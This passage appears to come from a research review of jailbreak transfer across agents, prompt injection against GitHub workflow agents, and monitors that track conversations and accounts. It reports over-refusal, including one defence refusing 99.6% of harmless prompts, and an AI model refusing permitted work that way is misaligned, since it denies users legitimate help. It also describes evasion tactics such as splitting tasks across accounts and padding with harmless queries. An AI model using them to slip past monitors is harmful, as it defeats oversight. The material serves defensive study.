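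The 71% attack relied on knowing which safeguard had blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, which would remove that feedback. They think attacks transferred from a stand-in are harder to prevent, but suggest that companies keep their classifiers, and closely related ones, private.

### The same model inside an agent

An agent's software gives the model extra instructions and tools, and calls it repeatedly. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models in five existing science agents and compared each combination with the model alone, using 50 harmful chemistry requests. The table shows success rates for the PAIR attack.

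| Model | Alone | Range across five agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 8–30% |

GPT-5.5's low rate didn't carry over to any of the agents. PAIR wrote new prompts for each system, so this is evidence about the method and doesn't show whether prompts written for one system would work on another.

The DrugAgent agent raised the success rate of plain requests against GPT-5.2 from 2% to 72%, but made no difference for GPT-6 Luna. Another agent, CACTUS, made rewriting requests in the past tense less effective against all four models.

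Lee and colleagues ran PAIR only once per combination, GPT-5.5 filled all three judging roles, and no chemist checked the answers. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but a rise from 2% to at least 38% in five agents is unlikely to be an accident.

Shahriar and colleagues don't know which part of the agents caused the change. They favour the explanations already suggested for coding and browser agents, which are pressure to finish the task and inputs unlike those in safety training. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests were harder to tell apart along a model's internal refusal direction in an agent setting. A weaker refusal signal is probably only part of the explanation, because *Behavior Beyond Text* found that restoring the signal eliminated only a minority of unsafe tool calls in four of five models.

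An agent's software can also make a model refuse more. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful AgentHarm tasks as basic tool-using agents. They refused more than 90% when given a safety-reasoning step and a tool for refusing, without further training. In AgentHarm's own tests, GPT-4o had refused half of the plain requests, so the refusal rate without these additions also seems to depend on how researchers set up the agent.

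*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found much smaller average effects in 60,112 tests of six models, but these tests covered bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, not jailbreaks. Two of three kinds of agent software lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point, and the third lowered it by 7.3. The third kind often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so it changed the test as well as the software around the model. The averages also hid opposite effects on different models. On the same questions about flattery, the third kind lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Agents are therefore not always less safe than their models, though a particular agent can't be assumed to be as safe as its model.

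### When compliance has no consequence

Persuading the model is only the first step in getting an agent to do something, because there may also be limits on what the agent can do. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that automate jobs such as code review on GitHub. The attacks were prompt injections by outsiders, not jailbreaks by the user, but such limits apply to both.

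Three of those limits matter most. The agent's permitted commands determine which actions it can take. Isolation determines whether it can reach passwords, files or the network. Its output channels determine whether it can send what it finds to the attacker. An agent might comply with a request to reveal a password but be unable to read it or send it to the attacker.

Fendley and colleagues tested two existing attack methods on nine combinations of model and workflow. Software outside the model enforced limits in two of the three workflows, and the third had no strong limits.

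| Workflows | Method | Agent attempted the harmful action | Attacker reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits (6 pairings) | AutoDAN-Turbo | 2 | 0 |
| Enforced limits (6 pairings) | Search-based | 3 | 0 |
| No strong limits (3 pairings) | AutoDAN-Turbo | 2 | 2 |
| No strong limits (3 pairings) | Search-based | 3 | 3 |

A test that counted only compliance would have recorded five successes in the first two rows, although none led to harm. The sample is small, with three trials per pairing and up to ten rounds in each.

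Enforced limits do not always stop an attack. Fendley and colleagues' own method, which accounts for what the agent can do, reached its goal in all nine pairings. Without that information, it still persuaded the agent in all nine but reached the goal in only five. They also identified 4,174 vulnerable workflows among the 112,568 they collected from GitHub. Partial limits often left another route open, for example by isolating files but not the network.

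They recommend controlling who can start the agent, giving it only the access its job requires, and restricting where its output can go. These measures help much less when the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, because the user has what they wanted as soon as the model replies.

### When a result no longer reproduces

A jailbreak that worked in March may fail in June on a product with the same name. The provider may have updated the model or added a filter, the first success may have been luck, or the two tests may have differed.

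Hosted models do change without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent hourly queries to 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) for over four months. They detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

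The method detects a shift in token probabilities but can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Many of the changes it detected may have had no effect on safety. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about suspected changes, and none would give details. They also cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt.

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, note that ordinary service monitoring, which tracks measures such as speed, can miss changes to the model behind an endpoint. They also found that the same model was substantially more stable at some hosting companies than at others. Reasons for unannounced changes include safety updates and cost savings, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

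The reason an attack stops working is occasionally known. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) states that its main results could no longer be reproduced by August 2026 because providers had acted on the researchers' warning. Without that statement, someone who repeated the experiment later might have concluded that the original results were wrong.

Chance is another possible cause. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received different verdicts across the runs. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most probable token, 5% to 12% did. Larsen attributes the differences at temperature zero to small hardware variations and inconsistent judging. The study used plain requests,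 so its figures may not apply to jailbreaks.

An attack that still works can fail repeatedly. If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. A researcher would need to replay it nine times to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it succeed, or 59 times if it succeeds only 5% of the time.

Finally, a jailbreak's measured success rate may change because the second experiment differs from the first. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) couldn't reproduce some published success rates. They point to different definitions of success, newer target models, and attacks tuned to one model that worked poorly on others. They also lost two of their ten models when the hosting company changed its catalogue. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that rebuilds published attacks, came within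 0.4 points of the original result for one attack but differed by 13.5 points for another. For a third, the researchers had to replace a helper model that was no longer available.

A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a provider has fixed anything. Running the attack on the old version, if the provider still offers it, would help to show whether the replay failed because of an update or by chance.

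### What safe results and working attacks establish

A jailbreak's success or failure in one deployment may not carry over to another. PAIR rarely worked on GPT-5.5 on its own but often worked when the model was inside an agent. AutoDAN's prompts for Llama 3.1 8B almost stopped working under a different system prompt.

One confirmed jailbreak proves that a deployment was vulnerable on that date, but a test that finds none covers only the attacks that someone tried. An attack that worked on an old deployment is a good reason to test the new one. If the attack fails there, that is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can rerun the method that produced it against the new deployment.

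An attacker who only wants harmful text can look for the weakest of many products built on the same model, but one who wants a particular company's data has to get past that company's deployment, including its permissions. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever a developer changes an agent's model, instructions, tools or control software, which seems right given how much their results changed.

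### What a study must hold constant

To show that an attack carries over between deployments, and to identify what makes the difference, a study should change one feature and keep the rest of these the same:

- the exact model version, its host and its numerical precision, since some hosts serve compressed copies
- the temperature, reasoning setting and maximum reply length
- the system prompt, filters, tools and permissions
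- the conversation history, including any replies left by another model after a switch mid-chat
- the harmful requests, and either the exact messages (for replay) or the method, attacker model and budget (for method transfer)
- the number of attempts, the judge and the rule for counting a success
- the testing period, with runs on the two deployments alternating so that an unannounced update is less likely to affect only one

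The study should also send the plain requests to both deployments, and replay the successful attacks on the original deployment to see how often they work again. For agents, it should record compliance and consequences separately.

Outsiders can rarely meet all these conditions on a commercial product, because they can't see its system prompt or filters. They can show that an attack worked on one product and failed on another during the same week, but not which part of the second product stopped it. They can control all the conditions with an open-weight model, but the system they test may have few of a commercial product's safeguards.

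## How much of an interaction a safeguard must see

A safeguard can recognise an attack only if the text it checks contains enough evidence of one. A filter that reads each message separately may catch a one-shot jailbreak but miss an attack with the same aim spread over ten messages. Reading a whole conversation, or everything a user has sent, provides more evidence, but it also exposes more private text and creates new ways to block honest users by mistake.

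### One task in four requests

Suppose a company forbids its assistant to help plan surprise parties, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. A user asks four things:

1. What food can I prepare in advance for 20 people?
2. How can I decorate a living room in under an hour?
3. What would keep a friend out of the house until seven on Saturday?
4. Can you write a message asking people to come at half past six and park round the corner?

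| What a reviewer can read | What the reviewer knows |
|---|---|
| Request 3 alone | Someone wants a friend to be out, perhaps for a surprise, a repair or a burglary |
| All four requests in one chat | Guests will arrive half an hour before the friend, so this is almost certainly a surprise party |
| The files an agent writes | Even if each message says only "add the next item", the finished schedule shows the plan |
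| One of four separate chats | No more than a single request shows |
| Four chats linked to one account | As much as one long chat shows, if the same person wrote them all |

If the user spreads the requests over four accounts, or sends some of them to a model running at home, no company can read the whole plan.

The example also shows why it is difficult to time a refusal. After the second request, the user could be planning an ordinary dinner, so a refusal would be a mistake, but the user has everything they need once the fourth reply is given.

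### Which attacks need a wider view

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish monitors that read one turn, one session or several linked sessions. They argue that a monitor can usually recognise escalating dialogues and changes of strategy only by following a session. Attacks that branch or that split a task across sessions require a monitor to link several conversations. They add that reading more of an interaction need not delay a response, because a monitor can update its assessment as each message arrives.

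The argument by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues is convincing for split tasks but weaker for branching attacks. A provider may have to link the branches to notice the search, but a successful branch contains a complete jailbreak, which a monitor could catch by reading that conversation alone. They based their conclusions about both types on analysis and tested only attacks within single conversations.

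Stopping some multi-turn attacks may not require a session-level monitor. In more than half of the successful two-message attacks that Wei and colleagues shortened, the last message alone was enough, so a good single-message filter might have stopped it.

For weak-to-strong attacks, how much a safeguard must see depends on what the weaker model does. If it writes the messages, the provider can treat the attack like any other conversation. If it does the harmful part of a divided task, the provider can read only the harmless-looking part. If it steers the word choices of a privately run model, the provider can't read any of the interaction.

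### Screening one prompt with small models

The narrowest scope is a single prompt. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses the transfer of jailbreaks between models to improve screening at this level. Its safeguard sends each prompt to a small "draft" model with 125 or 135 million parameters, at least a hundred times smaller than the models the safeguard protects. The draft model writes 20 replies, and an existing classifier, LlamaGuard 2, checks each reply together with the prompt. If the classifier flags more than 15% of the replies as unsafe, the safeguard does not pass the prompt to the large model.

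This check can succeed even if a jailbreak doesn't work reliably on the draft model. Harmless prompts produced almost no unsafe replies, so even a few unsafe replies in 20 are a warning.

The better of two draft models reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with LlamaGuard 2 reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for the suffix attack GCG but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, whose prompts transferred less well to small models. Cai and colleagues don't make clear whether these figures are percentage-point or relative reductions.

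The safeguard accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as LlamaGuard 2 alone, but it may accept fewer in real use. In a separate test, it accepted about 95% at a 20% threshold, and the 15% threshold used against attacks is stricter. The harmless prompts were also everyday tasks such as writing and reasoning, and did not include questions from nurses or security staff that might look suspicious.

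The method blocked attacks in about a second, while waiting for the large model's full reply and checking it could take minutes. But Cai and colleagues tested only single prompts. A draft model's answers to the four party requests would look as harmless as the requests themselves.

### Scoring a conversation as it develops

THRD, a defence by Ma and colleagues, adds up evidence over a conversation without retraining the protected model. It rates each new message from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation looks like an attack and whether the model's last reply could help someone do harm. The score for a new message is

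F = R + [1 − (R − 1)/4] × H

where R is the message's rating and H combines the other two judgements from the previous turn. H is zero if neither found a problem.

THRD answers normally if the score is 2 or lower, answers with extra safety constraints if it is between 2 and 3.5, and refuses above that. A message rated 2 would normally get an answer without those constraints, but if H is 1, its score rises to 2.75 and THRD applies them. For a message rated 5, the history makes no difference. THRD also adds a penalty if the score has risen or stayed level over three turns. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

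Ma and colleagues compared THRD with PROACT and SAGE, two single-prompt defences that they applied to each message separately. The table shows success rates on HarmBench requests. The last column shows the share of prompts refused in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that can look dangerous.

| Model and defence | X-Teaming | Tempest | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 100% | 84.3% | 9.6% |
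| Qwen2.5 7B, PROACT | 63.5% | 2.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SAGE | 86.2% | 4.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, THRD | 4.0% | 2.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 86.7% | 84.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, PROACT | 47.4% | 2.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SAGE | 17.5% | 6.7% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, THRD | 1.6% | 0.6% | 18.8% |

THRD did far better than the single-prompt defences against X-Teaming, but only slightly better against Tempest, which branches into several conversations. This supports the view that a provider can sometimes stop a branching attack without linking the branches.

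Ma and colleagues also removed parts of THRD to test what each contributed. Against X-Teaming on Llama 3 8B, rating each message was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 86.7% to 33.3%. Adding the rest of THRD, including its judgements about the conversation and the replies, cut it to 1.6%. Single messages therefore contained much of the evidence, but reading the conversation removed most of the remaining successes.

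THRD also reportedly first refused at the second message or later in over 70% of attacks. This is weaker evidence that the history matters, since that message may have been harmful enough by itself to prompt a refusal.

THRD refused 2.8 percentage points more of the harmless XSTest prompts on both models. Ma and colleagues attribute most wrong refusals to alarming words in innocent questions, such as "kill" when asking how to stop a computer process. But XSTest uses single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often THRD would shut down a long, harmless conversation. If each harmless message independently had a 1% chance of triggering a refusal, about 26% of 30-message conversations would end in a permanent block (1 − 0.99³⁰).

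Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent block may be too cautious for general-purpose products. Such a product could drop the block and keep most of the protection, since X-Teaming's success rate rose only from 1.6% to 5.2% without it. The delay of about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on the single graphics card they used is harder to accept.

### Blocking the reply that completes the plan

THRD judges a reply only after the user has received it, when that one reply may already have given them what they needed to cause harm. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, a monitor trained to read the conversation and the model's proposed reply before the user receives it. TurnGate looks for the first reply that would give the user enough to carry out the harmful aim. In the party example, it should let the answer about food through and block the one that completes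 the plan.

Shen and colleagues built a set of conversations for this purpose, with branching attacks, harmless conversations that closely resemble them, and labels for the first reply that enables harm. A monitor trained without the harmless conversations could learn to block a whole subject. They report that TurnGate detects harmful intent much better than earlier defences while rarely refusing harmless users.

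Wei and colleagues later tested how TurnGate should learn from a long conversation. In training, it decides at each turn whether to pass or block the reply, and receives a reward, rᵢ. The original method trains each decision on the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Wei and colleagues limited this to the next K turns:

Aᵢ = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rᵢ₊ₖ

With K = 0, the monitor learns only from the current turn's reward. Longer windows generally performed better at TurnGate's standard blocking threshold, but the differences almost disappeared when Wei and colleagues chose the best threshold for each version on separate validation data. A combined accuracy score that penalises blocking too early then had a standard deviation of only 0.16% across the windows.

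Short reward windows were therefore enough for training, but every version of the monitor still read the same dialogue, so the result is not evidence that a monitor can ignore earlier messages when deciding whether to block. The result suggests that developers should set the threshold carefully before concluding that one training method is better.

*Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, criticises THRD and TurnGate for reducing a conversation to a single score. It also cites an analysis showing that an average of per-message risks can't be sufficient. In the party example, if all four requests get the lowest rating, averaging the ratings won't reveal the plan. But the criticism applies only partly to THRD and TurnGate, because both also read the text of the conversation.

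### When a reply is also an action

An agent's reply can run code or change files before anyone reads it. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) therefore argues for checking the conversation before the model replies. But such a check can't use evidence that appears only in the reply. The agent's software could instead hold any action until a monitor has read the reply, but this would delay every step.

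A safeguard can also check the agent's files. In the Copilot experiment, the assistant wrote harmful text into project files, so a monitor that read only its chat messages could have missed it. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues also cite attacks in which tool-using agents pass parts of a harmful task through saved files. They recommend testing whether safeguards can still trace the origin of text after an agent has summarised, changed or stored it. This is a research proposal without measured results. A file scanner would also have to allow harmful text that belongs in legitimate projects, such as a spam filter's training data.

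### Linking separate sessions

Experiments show that moderation without memory of earlier conversations can miss harmful intent that an attacker spreads across several of them. The benchmark by Brown and colleagues measures both this problem and how much help an attacker gains. A detector has to distinguish between parts of two kinds of biosecurity and cybersecurity questions: dangerous ones that safety-trained models refuse, and others that they answer.

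Brown and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3, reading one query at a time, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on divided questions. After training on examples of the attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76. Divided questions were harder to detect both before and after training, as one would expect if much of the evidence lies in the combination of queries.

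Brown and colleagues then gave detectors a memory of each user's queries. The simplest version keeps only the most recent ones, so an attacker can defeat it by asking harmless questions until the suspicious ones drop out. Another version keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious queries, however old they are, and a model reads them together. With this memory, AUROC for divided questions rose from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. The larger model was apparently better at recognising how the queries fitted together.

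A detector with an AUROC of 0.86 is useful for deciding which accounts to examine, but too weak for automatic bans. Even a much better detector would mostly flag honest users, because serious attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a million users are attackers, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 80 attackers and about 10,000 honest users.

### Attackers who know about the safeguard

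Brown and colleagues tested an attacker who adapts to their defence by mixing in harmless questions. Keeping the most suspicious queries helped, but the attacker could still significantly raise the false-alarm rate of every detector tested. A provider would then have to block more honest users to catch the same number of attackers.

The evidence for the other defences is weaker. X-Teaming and Tempest adapt to the target's replies, so they could respond to THRD's refusals, but Ma and colleagues did not test an attack designed around THRD's scoring. They acknowledge that such an attack, or one that escalates over a much longer conversation, might do better. Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate also works on attack methods and target models other than those in its main tests, but an attacker who could practise against TurnGate would be a harder test. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*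 excludes attackers who adapt to its detector.

Cai and colleagues discuss an attacker who looks for a prompt that works on the large model but not on the draft model. They argue that this search would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens, but they didn't run it. Their argument applies mainly to attacks that optimise individual tokens, and less to attackers who rewrite prompts in ordinary language or make requests too complicated for a tiny model to understand.

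### Privacy, shared accounts and honest researchers

Brown and colleagues answer the objection about cost by noting that their monitor stores only a few queries per user and needs one extra model call for each new query. This addresses storage better than privacy. The 30 most suspicious-looking queries could easily include a user's questions about drugs, self-harm or an abusive partner. A provider could limit how long it keeps these queries, but a patient attacker could then wait until they are deleted.

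Brown and colleagues also mention Clio, which groups conversations to find coordinated abuse. Anthropic designed it to preserve privacy, and it may reveal a new type of attack without a person reading every chat. But Brown and colleagues point out that Clio has no published accuracy figures and isn't designed to defend against individual users.

**Shared accounts.** If four colleagues share an account, a monitor may mistake their unrelated questions for parts of a single plan. A business that serves thousands of customers through one account creates the same problem on a larger scale, and one attacker's queries may be hard to spot among everyone else's. A provider could ask such businesses to send a separate identifier for each customer, but it would have to trust them to do so correctly.

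An attacker can also spread a task over several accounts. Brown and colleagues reply that opening accounts takes time and money, that providers could require stronger identity or payment checks, and that switching between accounts may look unusual. They cite Anthropic's disruption of the espionage campaign run through Claude Code as evidence that banning accounts can help. But stronger identity checks take anonymity away from honest users.

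Security testers and biologists may ask the same questions as attackers for legitimate reasons. Brown and colleagues' test covers part of this problem by including harmless users who ask about hazardous subjects, but it leaves out researchers with a good reason to ask the questions that models refuse. Even the full conversation history may not distinguish these researchers from an attacker who tells a convincing story. Verifying them in advance, as Anthropic does for some life-science organisations, is probably more reliable than guessing their purpose from their messages.

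Providers can also reduce the harm caused by a safeguard's mistakes. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes moderators that read the dialogue and, when they detect a risk, add a warning to the user's message so that the model can decide whether to continue. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues suggest escalating a conversation for review once enough evidence accumulates. Both responses are milder than a ban, but if people do the review, a false alarm lets a stranger read a private conversation.

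**Open-weight models.** None of these safeguards can stop an attack that takes place entirely on private hardware, where no provider is watching.

Brown and colleagues reply that monitoring hosted models remains worthwhile as long as they offer something the attacker lacks, such as greater ability, faster hardware, better tools or access to private data. The argument holds even if the attacker has a copy of the same model. It is weaker for tasks that the attacker can complete equally well without the hosted service.
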